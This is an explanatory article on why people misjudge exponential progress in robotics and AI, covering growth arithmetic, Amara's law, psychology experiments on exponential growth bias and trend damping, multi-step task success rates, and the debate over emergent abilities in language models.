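# Slow early progress and exponential trends: how people misjudge the pace of robotics

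## Why does exponential improvement look flat at first?

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per period. Some measures of technology, most famously computing speed per dollar, have grown roughly this way for decades. While a quantity is small, a constant percentage of it is small too, so years of steady improvement can look like stagnation. Later the same percentage yields large gains, and people who forecast from recent gains will expect too little.

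Engineers made a version of this argument about aircraft and radar in the 1960s, and commentators now make it about robots and artificial intelligence. Nobody disputes the arithmetic, but whether a particular technology grows exponentially and whether people reason the way the argument assumes are empirical questions.

### The arithmetic

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period, and the time it takes to double a quantity, the doubling time, stays the same however large the quantity becomes. With a starting value y0 and a doubling time d, the value after a time t is

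y(t) = y0 · 2^(t/d)

A quantity that grows 7% a year doubles in about ten years. At 41% a year it doubles in two years, and at 100% it doubles in one.

A system might start at 0.1% of a target level of performance and double every year. Someone extrapolating linearly from the most recent year would expect the same absolute gain in every future year.

| Year | Level (% of target) | Gain in past year (points) | Years left if that gain repeats | Years left if doubling continues |
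|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 998 | 9 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 248 | 7 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 60 | 5 |
| 7 | 12.8 | 6.4 | 14 | 3 |
| 9 | 51.2 | 25.6 | 2 | 1 |

After doubling every year for five years, the system has reached only 3.2% of its target. At the fifth year's gain of 1.6 points a year, it would need about 60 more years to get there. If it keeps doubling, it will need about five, because five more doublings multiply 3.2% by 32, and about half of the total progress will come in the final year.

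The linear forecast also shrinks much faster than time passes, falling from 998 years to 60 in four years. Someone who repeated the forecast every year might well conclude that the technology had suddenly sped up, although its growth rate had never changed. If the target is R times the present level, reaching it takes 2(R − 1) years by repeating last year's gain and log2 R years by doubling every year, so the two forecasts differ most when the system is furthest from its goal.

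An error in the target changes an exponential forecast much less than an error in the doubling time. If the target is ten times higher, the exponential forecast rises from five years to a little over eight, while the linear forecast rises from 60 years to more than 600. But if the doubling time is two years instead of one, the exponential forecast rises from five years to ten, and if the doubling stops, the forecast no longer holds.

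The inventor Ray Kurzweil gives the growth of the Internet as another example in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). Over two years in the 1980s, the network grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes, and the public didn't notice. A decade later, it grew from 20 million to 80 million nodes in the same length of time, and the effect was conspicuous. Both were fourfold increases, but the second added 60 million nodes rather than 60,000.

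### The missing bend

On a graph with a linear vertical scale running up to 100%, the line in the example stays near the bottom for about six years before it turns sharply upward. Kurzweil (2005) printed a chart like this in *The Singularity Is Near*, marked the turn as the "knee of the curve", and wrote that technology was then just beginning to reach it.

An exponential curve has no knee, or point where it turns from flat to steep. A chart of the first five years of the example, with an axis that tops out at 3.2%, starts flat and ends steep. A chart of years five to ten, with an axis that tops out at 102.4%, looks identical, because every value is 32 times the value five years earlier and the top of the axis is 32 times higher too. The same is true of any two periods of equal length. An observer at any date who scales a chart to the data so far will therefore see a long flat past and a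 steep present, and will think the knee has just gone by.

An exponential curve bends most sharply where its slope, as drawn on the page, is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Where that point falls depends on the scale of the vertical axis. Doubling the value at the top of the axis while keeping the graph the same size moves the sharpest bend to the right by exactly one doubling time.

A logarithmic scale removes the illusion. Equal distances on the axis represent equal ratios, so the step from 0.1% to 0.2% takes up as much room as the step from 50% to 100%, and exponential growth appears as a straight line. If that line bends, the growth rate has changed. Kurzweil plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and found that the line curved upward even on a logarithmic scale. He estimated that this measure doubled every three years between 1910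 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote.

Kurzweil defined the knee of the curve as the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable. He knew that it was not a mathematical feature, and he conceded that growth rates remain finite even where the curve looks vertical. Taken literally, his definition marks when an observer starts to pay attention, which depends on what that person is watching and how large a change they care about.

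The same book has a parable about a lake where lily pads double every few days. The owner sees pads on less than 1% of the water, judges it safe to take a holiday, and comes back a few weeks later to find the lake covered and the fish dead. Seven doublings were enough. It's a good illustration of the flat start, and it also contains a limit that the moral passes over, since the pads can't cover more than the whole lake. Growth that starts out nearly exponential, then slows and levels off at a ceiling, follows an S-curve. In its simplest form, with a ceiling K,

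y(t) = K / (1 + (K/y0 − 1) · 2^(−t/d))

If growth in the worked example levels off at a ceiling exactly equal to the target, the system reaches 3.1% after five years instead of 3.2%, but only gets halfway after ten. It is therefore hard to tell from the early years alone which curve a technology is on. In a discussion question about Kurzweil's economic forecasts, Econlib (2005) asked readers how anyone would know that the economy was on the path to much higher growth until it was almost there.

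### Kurzweil's "intuitive linear" view

Kurzweil made the best-known version of the psychological argument. He wrote that people remember recent experience most strongly, and that a short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line. As a result, he argued, even sophisticated commentators assume the current pace of change will continue for the next ten or hundred years. He called this the "intuitive linear" view and contrasted it with a "historical exponential" view.

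Over a short stretch, an exponential curve is almost a straight line. A line drawn at the curve's present slope misses the true value by only about 0.2% after a tenth of a doubling time, but after five doubling times the true value is about seven times the line's value. Psychologists have run experiments on how people judge such curves, but Kurzweil relied on anecdotes. He recalled a Nobel laureate who dismissed self-replicating nanotechnology as a hundred years off, and a 2003 conference where almost every speaker used the past fifty years as a model for the next fifty. At that conference James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, predicted that within fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil answered that they would arrive in five to ten. Ten years passed without one, so people who expect exponential progress can also expect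 too much.

Kurzweil also made a far stronger claim, that technological change in general is exponential, with the overall rate of progress doubling every decade. He concluded that a century's worth of progress at the 2001 rate would take only 25 years. If the rate doubles smoothly, 25 years yield about 67 years' worth, and a full century's worth takes about 30 years; his figure comes out exactly if one applies the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade. A bigger problem is that "progress" has no unit. One can count transistors on a chip or Internet nodes, but whether progress as a whole has doubled depends on which advances one chooses to list. In *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity Is Near*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one complaint was that he seemed to have picked favourable examples and left out the many technologies that broke his law. A reply reasonably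 objected that the complaint was of little use without specifics.

Forecasters can also guess too low without thinking linearly. Deep Plum's *Conservatives* quotes a 1967 passage by F. H. Clauser, from a study group report at the National Academy of Sciences, about old predictions of aircraft speeds, engine power and radar range. Clauser wrote that people who compared such predictions with what later happened "invariably" found that engineers and scientists had been conservative. He thought the problems immediately in front of them looked so formidable that they imagined a natural barrier ahead and expected the curve to flatten. Someone who reasons this way may forecast even less progress than a straight line would give.

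### Amara's law

People who make this argument often cite Amara's law, the saying that people expect too much of a new technology in the short run and too little in the long run. It is named after Roy Amara, an engineer who for many years headed the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in California.

The attribution rests mainly on the word of Amara's colleagues. Atkins (2001), in *Amara's law*, passed on an email from Richard Dalton of the Institute, who wrote that a remark then credited to the forecaster Paul Saffo was really Amara's, and that people at the Institute disagreed about the exact wording. Saffo agreed that it was Amara's, and the writer Matt Ridley prints Saffo's account in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*. Saffo worked under Amara from 1984, had the saying in his research journals from the mid-1980s, and supposed that it first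 appeared in a report from the 1960s or perhaps the 1970s. Amara did not name the law after himself and was uneasy when others did. By Saffo's account, vaguer forms of the idea go back to the early 1900s, and Amara added a crisp wording and a link to business forecasting.

Later sources are more definite about the date but no better documented. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* (2026) gives 1978 but names no publication. Farnam Street's *Gates' Law* says Amara made the remark to colleagues in the 1960s, but calls him only the most probable source. Boing Boing's *Roy Amara, forecaster, RIP* (2008), an obituary by a colleague at the Institute, opens with the now standard wording.

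The evidence is firmer for the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider, who wrote in *Libraries of the Future* (1965) that people overrate what one year can bring and underrate what five or ten can. Futility Closet sets this passage beside Amara's. Licklider called the idea "a modern maxim", so he didn't claim to have originated it either. Bill Gates's version, with two years and ten, dates from the 1996 edition of *The Road Ahead*, according to the quotation collection WIST (2023). Amara very probably did say something similar, but the evidence that he said it first is weak.

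The versions also disagree about when people switch from expecting too much to expecting too little. According to Licklider's maxim, people already expect too little five or ten years ahead. Ridley thinks they expect too much for the first ten years, get it about right at fifteen and expect too little at twenty. A ten-year forecast is therefore too low by Licklider's version and too high by Ridley's. Amara's own wording doesn't specify a number of years, so it is hard to refute and not much use for correcting a particular forecast.

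Exponential arithmetic explains only the half of the saying about underestimating the long run. In the worked example, linear extrapolation from year five gives 4.8% for year six, when the true figure is 6.4%. The extrapolation is too low from the first year and stays too low, so it can't explain why people overestimate the short run. Kurzweil suggested that they do so because they leave out necessary details.

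### Measure, capability and deployment

Many of those details lie outside the machine. It helps to distinguish underlying measures, capability and deployment. An underlying measure is a quantity that tracks improvement continuously, such as an error rate, a speed or a cost, whether or not the public notices the improvement. Capability is what a system can do under stated test conditions. Deployment is routine use outside tests, at a stated scale. Kurzweil's charts plot underlying measures, while Amara's law concerns effects on the world, which mostly come after deployment.

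Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026), a column on the economics of the saying, attributes short-run overestimates of a technology to what happens after the engineers have finished. A product that is clearly better in isolation still has to get through procurement, compatibility checks, staff training and resistance from people with settled routines. VideaHealth, for example, built software that finds cavities in dental X-rays. A curve of its detection accuracy would not have predicted why dentists bought it. They didn't mind the help, but they wanted the coloured overlays, which they could show to patients who were reluctant to have a filling.

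The column explains the long-run error without an exponential curve. Firms copy what works, build complementary products and reorganise around the technology, and these changes accumulate in ways no single designer could foresee. MP3 compression had made it technically possible to send music over a network, but the record industry had no licences or payment system for it, and for some years the visible results were lawsuits and falling revenue. Subscription streaming took about two more decades to emerge. Electricity was even slower. Ridley notes that inventors had perfected bulbs, dynamos, turbines and motors by 1885, but factories began to change only in the early twentieth century.

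So a trend in one of these things may not appear in the others. If each further step in usefulness requires the underlying measure to double, exponential growth in the measure gives only linear growth in usefulness. A robot gripper's error rate could halve every year while no warehouse buys the gripper, because it still drops too many parcels or doesn't fit the conveyor. Adoption can also grow after the technical problem is solved. Digital music spread to most listeners long after engineers had made the files small enough to send.

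## Do people perceive exponential growth as linear?

Psychologists have studied this question since the 1970s, mostly by describing something that grows by a constant percentage and asking people to guess its future value without a calculator. Experiments have repeatedly found that the guesses are usually too low. Researchers call this exponential growth bias and often explain it by saying that people treat exponential growth as linear. That explanation is less certain than the finding itself, because many people do expect growth to speed up, though not nearly enough, and because people also guess too low when a trend is linear.

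### Forecasts from a known growth rate

The usual starting point is *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), in which the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to forecast pollution from tables and graphs. The forecasts fell well short. Wagenaar and Sagaria described them with a formula that Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, compare with later ones. With y0 again as the starting value and d as the doubling time, the value a person expects after a time t is

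b(t) = α · y0 · 2^(βt/d)

where α is at least 1 and β is above 0 and at most 1. Someone for whom both equal 1 makes no error. Someone with a β of 0.5 acts as if the doubling time were twice as long as it really is, and an α above 1 raises the whole forecast and makes up part of the shortfall. A person who fits this formula isn't thinking linearly at all. They expect exponential growth, but too little of it.

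The economists Levy and Tasoff proposed a different formula, a weighted average of the correct exponential forecast and a linear one. With all the weight on the linear part, it describes someone who adds the first period's gain again in every later period. The two formulas are hard to tell apart over a short period. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 32 after five years. The purely linear thinker expects 6, and someone with a β of 0.5 and an α of 1 expects 5.7. After ten years the true value is 1,024, and the same two people expect 11 and 32. Both formulas predict only people's answers, not how people arrive at them.

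Schonger and Sele ran an experiment in March 2020 with 227 people, nearly all of them students at Swiss universities in subjects outside science and engineering. The participants read about a country with 974 cases of an infectious disease and guessed how many it would have after 30 days. One group was given the daily growth rate and the other the equivalent doubling time. Each participant made one guess for a slow outbreak and one for a fast outbreak.

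| Growth as stated | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who guessed too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% a day | 12,923 | 5,000 | 65% |
| Doubling every 8 days | 13,105 | 15,000 | 41% |
| 26% a day | 999,253 | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | 997,376 | 256,000 | 67% |

The two wordings describe the same outbreaks apart from rounding, yet for the fast outbreak the median answer was 17 times higher with a doubling time. A likely reason is that people can count doublings. The fast outbreak doubles every three days, so it doubles ten times in 30 days, which multiplies any starting number by about a thousand. The slow outbreak doubles just under four times in 30 days, and rounding up to four gives about 15,600, close to the median answer. A growth rate of 26% offers no such shortcut. Even with a doubling time, two-thirds of the group guessed too low for the fast outbreak.

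Someone in the growth-rate group who extrapolated linearly, adding the first day's new cases every day, would have answered about 3,600 for the slow outbreak and 8,600 for the fast one. The median answers were higher, though the median of 15,000 for the fast outbreak is still far closer to the linear answer than to a million. The median participant answered as if cases doubled every 12.7 days instead of every 8 in the slow outbreak, and every 7.6 days instead of every 3 in the fast one. No fixed mixture of linear and exponential forecasts gives both medians, because the exponential part would need a weight of about 15% in the slow outbreak and less than 1% in the fast one. Wagenaar and Sagaria's formula can match both, with a β of about 0.25 and an α of about 2.7, but a formula with two adjustable numbers can match most pairs of answers.

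People who knew about the bias still showed it. At the end of the experiment, 83% of the growth-rate group and 91% of the doubling-time group said that most other participants would have guessed too low.

Schonger and Sele also asked how many infections the country would avoid if it slowed the outbreak from the fast rate to the slow one. The correct answer was about 985,000. The median answer was 8,600 in the growth-rate group and 82,000 in the doubling-time group. In both groups, more than half the participants gave a number smaller than the difference between their own two forecasts. People therefore judge the gap between two growth rates even worse than they judge either rate alone. This is relevant to technology, where people may disagree about whether a measure doubles every year or every two years, rather than whether it grows.

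The bias is much weaker when growth is slow and the horizon short. In a University of Utah doctoral dissertation, *Unaware or Unaccepting*, Meikle (2018) asked 455 Americans how much a one-dollar deposit would be worth after 20 and 40 years. Each participant saw one of six annual growth rates, from 10% to 500%, along with a few example values. Among those shown 10% growth, 61% guessed too low for year 20 and 79% for year 40. Among those shown 25%, 79% already guessed too low for year 20. A deposit doubles about 6.4 times in 20 years at 25% and 5.5 times in 40 years at 10%, so the number of doublings may matter more than the growth rate or the number of years alone. At 50%, the correct answer for year 20 was $3,325 and the median error was $3,285, which implies a typical guess of about $40.

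### Recalling a curve that has already happened

In these experiments, the researchers told participants how fast the quantity grew. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, tested a situation closer to that of someone following a technology in the news. They asked Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to guess the total number of coronavirus cases on each of the past five days, from 17 to 21 March 2020, without telling them what sort of curve to expect.

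The average guesses lay almost on a straight line, with a slight upward bend. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. The growth that participants reported over the period was 45.7% smaller than the actual growth. (The figure refers to the growth, so the case numbers themselves were not 45.7% too low.)

The straight line that best fits a curve that bends upwards runs above it in the middle and below it at both ends. Lammers and colleagues found a slightly different pattern, since their participants also guessed too high on the first day. A straight line that is too shallow produces their pattern, as in this illustration, which starts at 100 cases and assumes a doubling every three days.

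| Day | Actual curve | Best-fitting line | Line with 45.7% less growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 92 | 126 |
| 2 | 126 | 130 | 147 |
| 3 | 159 | 167 | 167 |
| 4 | 200 | 205 | 188 |
| 5 | 252 | 243 | 209 |

All three series have the same average, but only the last line is too high for three days and then too low for two. The best-fitting line is never off by more than about 8% over so short a period, so most of the error in the last column comes from the slope. The study is therefore good evidence that people underestimated the growth, but weaker evidence that they mistook a curve for a line. Someone who knew roughly how many cases there had been that week, but not how the number changed from day to day, might guess close to the average every day. Their guesses would show the same pattern even if the real growth had been linear.

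What people had heard about the virus also seems to have affected their estimates. Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did, and Lammers and colleagues linked this to President Trump's remarks playing down the virus.

In a second study, researchers told some participants that many people wrongly assume steady growth, and that US cases were doubling every three days. Those participants then recalled a curve with more of an upward bend. In a third study, all participants learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then forecast the number 15 days ahead. Those who wrote down four intermediate forecasts, three days apart, gave final estimates that were 173% higher on average than those of participants who made the forecast in one step.

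Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti-Corona Measures*, repeated the third study with 124 German politics students in November 2020, after politicians and reporters had been talking about exponential growth for months. The students who worked in steps gave estimates 142% higher than the others. Jäckle and Ettensperger also re-examined the original data and concluded that 10–15% of the American respondents had probably answered carelessly, entering very high numbers from the first step on. Such answers raise the averages, so they can't explain why people underestimated growth, but they do make the original 173% less trustworthy. The correction still worked among the German students, who answered more carefully.

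### Linear and logarithmic axes

A logarithmic scale turns exponential growth into a straight line, so it ought to help people who are good at extending straight lines. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* with 122 volunteers in April 2020. Each volunteer saw 20 graphs of the first 20 days of an imaginary epidemic and estimated the number of cases on day 30. The vertical axis was either linear or logarithmic, and it ran either to 1,000, which suited the data, or to 10,000, as it might if the graph also showed a more advanced epidemic.

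Volunteers' forecasts were too low in most conditions. For the faster epidemics, the forecasts were worst on a linear axis that ran to 10,000, which flattened the early growth along the bottom of the chart. With a logarithmic axis, the maximum made no difference, and forecasts for the slowest-growing epidemic were nearly correct. But for the three fastest epidemics, the logarithmic axis was hardly better than a linear axis with a suitable maximum, so a good part of the benefit came from making the early growth visible. Technology charts also hide early growth when a linear axis runs up to a distant target.

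Logarithmic axes can be harder to read than linear ones. Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, showed 95 Lithuanian students, half studying foreign languages and half computer science, a chart of invented daily coronavirus cases in Spain, Finland and the Czech Republic. Some saw it with a linear axis and others with a logarithmic one. The students had to read the number of cases in Spain on a particular day, and 86% chose the right answer with the linear axis, compared with 42% with the logarithmic one. On the logarithmic chart, the point lay halfway between the marks for 100 and 1,000, which means about 300, but many students chose 500. They also had to say which of two daily increases was larger, and 95% were right with the linear axis, compared with 42% with the logarithmic one.

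The order reversed when people made forecasts. When asked whether Czech cases were more likely to grow as they had in Spain or in Finland, 96% answered correctly from the logarithmic chart and 60% from the linear one. The last question was how many Czech cases there would be on day 10 (the correct answer was 640). With a linear axis, the language students guessed 282 on average and the computer scientists guessed 414. With a logarithmic axis, both groups guessed too high.

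Those high guesses could come from misreading the axis rather than from expecting too much growth. On a logarithmic axis, 640 lies about four-fifths of the way from 100 to 1,000. A student who extended the line perfectly but read its height as if the axis were linear would have answered about 825.

Before any teaching, the computer scientists did no better than the language students overall, though they were more confident. Wagenaar and Sagaria also found no advantage for people with more mathematical background. After two slides of explanation, the computer scientists improved more. Their average forecast from the linear chart rose from 414 to 615, while the language students' rose from 282 to 406.

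### Experiments on artificial intelligence

In *Unaware and Unaccepting* (2024), Meikle and Bonner reported two experiments on AI, rather than on viruses or bank deposits, with several hundred participants in the United States. They concluded that exponential growth bias leads people to underestimate AI, and that people reject the unwelcome implications of rapid progress even when they have predicted the growth rate themselves. One sample question asked participants to imagine that AI equals human intelligence in 20 years, and to say how positive they felt about that future.

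*People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*, the University of Kansas's announcement of the paper, includes an example from Meikle, who asks whether you would rather have a billion dollars or a penny doubled 64 times. The announcement gives the penny's final value as "more than 184 billion dollars", but the correct figure is about 184 quadrillion, a million times larger.

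Meikle's dissertation reports six studies of the same two claims, and the results are more mixed than the announcement suggests. In September 2017, he asked 213 people when computers or robots would be able to do various tasks, or whether they already could. By his reckoning, computers had already done four of the tasks, all between 2015 and 2017. The median participant expected three of these in 2020 (beating a person at matching images, beating a professional at poker and scanning legal documents for errors) and the fourth, identifying types of cancer, in 2030. Between 5% and 15% said computers would never do these things.

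People's knowledge was clearly out of date, but the study doesn't show that exponential growth contributed to this. Participants saw no growth curve, and two of the four achievements dated from the same year as the survey. The cancer example is also doubtful. Meikle's source was a television report on IBM's Watson system, which had matched doctors' choice of treatment in 99% of 1,000 cases. Choosing a treatment is a different task from identifying a type of cancer.

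Meikle's second study went against the hypothesis. If the bias makes ordinary people expect too little of AI, they should give later dates than experts do. Meikle asked 388 laypeople two questions from earlier expert surveys. Their median date for a 50% chance of a machine that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person was 2040, compared with the experts' 2045. For a machine that could pass as human in an hour of typed conversation, laypeople said 2030 and experts said 2040. The comparison is imperfect because the experts answered between 2009 and 2013 and the laypeople in 2017, but it gives no sign that laypeople expected slower progress than experts did.

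The fourth study tested whether people accept what their own estimates imply. Its 802 participants first chose how many times more intelligent humans are than computers, or computers than humans, with options from a hundred to a million. They then chose how fast computers become more intelligent, from 1% to 250% a year, and read what their two answers implied after 50 years. For example, someone who chose a thousand times in favor of humans and 50% a year read that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans. Participants rated their agreement with the result from 1 to 7. Another group did the same exercise with chimpanzees in place of humans.

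Average agreement was 4.29 for humans and 4.54 for chimpanzees, a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations. Among the 318 participants who had chosen a growth rate of 50% or more, the averages were 4.31 and 4.89, a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations. All four averages are above the midpoint of the scale, so "reject" is a strong word for how participants responded. They leaned slightly towards accepting what their figures implied, though a little less when humans were the ones overtaken.

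Meikle attributed the difference to wishful thinking, but the two groups may also have been rating different claims. Participants set the starting gap themselves, so the claim was easier to accept for those who believed that computers had already passed chimpanzees. Participants could also consistently believe that computers now improve by 50% a year and doubt that they will do so for another 50 years. Meikle acknowledged that some participants may not have thought of human and computer intelligence as being on one scale.

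Meikle's fifth study provides better evidence about unwelcome outcomes. In it, 639 people rated their agreement with forecasts such as the claim that by 2060 computers and robots will be capable of most tasks people can do today. Average agreement was 4.16 for the plain forecasts and 4.15 when Meikle added a pleasant consequence, such as freedom to pursue one's passions. With an unpleasant consequence, such as mass unemployment, it fell to 3.66, which is 0.39 standard deviations below the plain version. The extra claim alone can't explain the drop, since the pleasant versions had one too, but participants may have found mass unemployment less likely as well as less attractive.

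In the last study, with 909 participants, Meikle tested whether the two biases interact. He expected people to resist bad outcomes most strongly when growth was fastest. They did agree less with the bad outcome than with the good one (3.48 against 4.09), but the gap did not depend reliably on the growth rate. His data therefore support two separate findings, that people misjudge compound growth and that they are reluctant to believe bad news about technology. They don't show that misjudging compound growth causes people to underestimate AI.

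### Trend damping

Observers of technology face a harder problem than most participants in these experiments. The data are noisy, there may be no agreed measure of progress, and nobody tells observers that the growth is exponential. Schonger and Sele point out that people have to recognise an exponential process before they can correct for it, and that the popular belief that exponential growth is always very fast makes it harder to recognise. Someone who holds that belief will see slow early progress and rule out exponential growth. These experiments may therefore understate the problem. But the researchers also told participants to rely on intuition, whereas a real forecaster can use a spreadsheet. Meikle acknowledged this weakness in his own growth experiment.

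A bigger difference is that in an experiment the researcher decides that growth will continue, so anyone who expects it to slow is wrong by definition. Jäckle and Ettensperger told their students that the United States had 25,000 infections on 22 March and 50,000 on 25 March, and asked for the number on 9 April. The exponential answer is 1.6 million, which assumes five more doublings at the same speed, but growth slowed in the real pandemic. Hutzler and colleagues allowed for this by using imaginary epidemics whose growth rates fell throughout the 30 days, and most of their volunteers' forecasts were still too low.

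People tend to expect trends to weaken, even when the trends aren't exponential. Psychologists call this trend damping. Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues (2017) demonstrated it with linear trends in *Adaptive Anchoring Model*. They showed 1,620 people the average monthly earnings at a company over about four years and asked for the next month's figure. Earnings rose steadily, fell steadily or stayed level, with some random variation. People guessed too low when earnings were rising and too high when they were falling. Linear extrapolation would have got both about right. So people who underestimate an exponential curve may be treating it as a line, damping it, or doing both, and a low guess alone isn't enough to tell which.

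People's guesses depended on whether they saw the whole series at once or clicked through it month by month. For a steadily rising series, the month-by-month group guessed about £245 higher on average than the others if the earlier months stayed on the screen, and about £143 higher if they saw only the latest one. Earnings rose by about £21 a month, so the £245 difference amounts to nearly a year's growth. Kusev and colleagues' explanation is that people who see the whole graph start from something like its average and don't adjust far enough, whereas those who watch it unfold start from the most recent value. But when the researchers added one more month in which earnings returned to the overall average, watching month by month no longer helped.

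By this account, following a field as it develops should reduce damping, and a single disappointing result could bring it back. This plausibly describes how people follow robotics, but Kusev and colleagues tested people on salaries, and only for a few minutes.

In another explanation, summarised by Kusev and colleagues, Harvey and Reimers treat damping as an adaptation to the trends people normally meet. If steep trends in everyday life usually weaken, a person who expects them to weaken will usually be right, but will be wrong in an experiment where the trend never weakens. Their account also explains why people exaggerate shallow trends. Insufficient adjustment from the average can't easily explain this, because it should leave every forecast too close to the average. The adaptation account also fits the finding that people underestimate fast exponential growth more than slow growth, since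 few things in ordinary life grow by 26% a day.

*Acceleration Neglect in Trend Extrapolations* (2024) provides some evidence that even when people know surprises lie ahead, they neglect how much those surprises can speed up a trend, compared with how much they can slow it down. The proposed explanation is that people apply an everyday understanding of physical momentum to trends.

If damping is an adaptation, whether it counts as a mistake depends on the trend. It would help a forecaster predict a technology that was about to level off, but would have led them to underestimate computing power, which kept doubling for decades.

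## Why can steady gains go unnoticed and then seem sudden?

People who understand exponential growth can still miss it if they track the wrong measure. A robot's error rate may halve every year while the share of whole tasks it completes stays near zero. That share may then climb most of the way to 100% in about four years.

Steady improvement can go unnoticed because many tasks fail if any step fails, because pass/fail tests don't measure partial progress, and because people mostly notice machines that perform about as well as a person. The first two effects follow from simple arithmetic, but the evidence for the third is mostly anecdotal.

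### Tasks with many steps

Making a sandwich takes a robot dozens of grasps, moves and releases, and one bad grasp can ruin the result. Suppose a task has n steps, all of them must succeed, and each succeeds with probability p whatever happened in the others. The probability of completing the whole task is then

P = p^n

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | almost 0% |
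| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.004% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

Raising a robot's success rate on each step from 90% to 95% halves its errors, but the robot still fails a 50-step task more than nine times in ten. At 99%, it completes the task more than half the time.

The effect is easier to see over time, as in a hypothetical 50-step task where the error rate on each step starts at 40% and halves every year.

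| Year | Errors per step | Whole-task success | Gain in past year (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | almost 0% | – |
| 1 | 20% | 0.001% | 0.001 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 5% | 8% | 7 |
| 4 | 2.5% | 28% | 21 |
| 5 | 1.25% | 53% | 25 |
| 6 | 0.6% | 73% | 20 |
| 7 | 0.3% | 86% | 12 |

The error rate falls by the same proportion every year, but whole-task success follows an S-curve. An observer who ran 100 trials a year would almost certainly see no successes in years 0 and 1, and would have a 60% chance of seeing none in year 2. The success rate rises fastest in years 4 and 5, even though the error rate is still falling by the same proportion as before.

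The success rate for a whole task of n steps passes 50% when the error rate per step falls to about 0.69/n, which is 1.4% for 50 steps and 0.35% for 200. A task four times as long therefore needs two more halvings of the error rate, so in this example its success rate would rise in the same way two years later. Observers might see a series of "breakthroughs" on longer and longer tasks while the error rate per step kept halving at the same pace.

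The formula assumes that steps are independent, but in real tasks they aren't. If bad lighting makes a robot fail every step in 10% of its runs, and it completes every step in the rest, its success rate is 90% both per step and for the whole task. Clustered failures like these make the formula's estimate too low. The estimate can also be too high, especially if engineers measure each step from a perfect starting position. In a real run, a sloppy first fold makes the second fold harder. The steps also differ in difficulty, and if one of them works only half the time, perfecting the other 49 can't raise the whole task's success rate above 50%.

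Error recovery changes the result even more. If a robot notices every failed step and can try it again up to r times with the same chance of success, the effective success rate per step is

1 − (1 − p)^(r + 1)

If a robot succeeds at each step 90% of the time, allowing one retry per step raises that rate to 99%, and success on a 50-step task rises from 0.5% to 61%. Allowing two retries raises task success to 95%. A robot that learned to retry could therefore seem to improve suddenly without getting any better at a single attempt. But it has to detect its mistakes, and if it catches only half of them, one retry raises task success to only about 6%. The mistakes also have to be reversible, so retrying doesn't help if the robot breaks a glass.

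Robots can now recover from some errors. A survey of autonomous robots by the research organisation Epoch AI describes one from SkildAI that corrected misaligned earphones while putting them into their case, and one from Physical Intelligence that tidies bedrooms but often needs more than one try. Errors are harder to recover from in cooking, because the food keeps cooking while the robot tries again.

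According to the technology newsletter Understanding AI (2026), current robotics models aren't reliable enough for long tasks that string together tens or hundreds of different subtasks. Physical Intelligence's robot succeeded 52% of the time on a set of household challenges, such as peeling an orange and turning a sock inside out. If the attempts were independent, a robot with that success rate would complete five such tasks in a row about 4% of the time. With a 90% success rate on each task, it would complete all five 59% of the time.

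### Pass/fail scores

A pass/fail test can hide progress even on a single step. Imagine a robot that puts a peg into a hole and succeeds if it gets within 1 mm of the centre. Its aim scatters evenly around the centre, with a standard deviation in each direction that engineers halve every year. When the standard deviation is 8 mm, the robot succeeds 0.8% of the time. Over the next four years, its success rate rises to 3%, 12%, 39% and then 86%. The typical distance from the centre halves every year, but someone counting only successful insertions would see very little improvement in the first two years. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, defines a pass/fail score more generally as the probability that a continuous score exceeds a threshold, and notes that this probability can change sharply even when the continuous score changes smoothly.

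This became a well-known dispute in research on large language models, which produce text one token (a word, part of a word or a digit) at a time. In the early 2020s, researchers reported that these models gained some abilities abruptly once they reached a certain size. They called these abilities "emergent", meaning that smaller models lacked them and that extrapolating from smaller models could not have predicted them. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the choice of score had produced most of the apparent jumps.

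Schaeffer and colleagues used the multi-step formula again. If a model must get L digits right to receive any credit, its accuracy is roughly its accuracy on one digit raised to the power L. They acknowledged that digits aren't independent, but thought the approximation reproduced the reported jumps well enough. They then had models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they scored only fully correct answers, ability seemed to appear suddenly in the larger models, but when they scored the same answers by how many digits were wrong, ability improved smoothly with size.

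Small tests had added to the illusion of sudden gains. When Schaeffer and colleagues used more problems, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also reviewed earlier claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, and found that more than 92% of the claims came from two of its 39 preferred scoring methods. One gives credit only for an exact match with the right answer, and the other only if the model rates the right option as the most likely. The researchers also created "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh enough scoring method.

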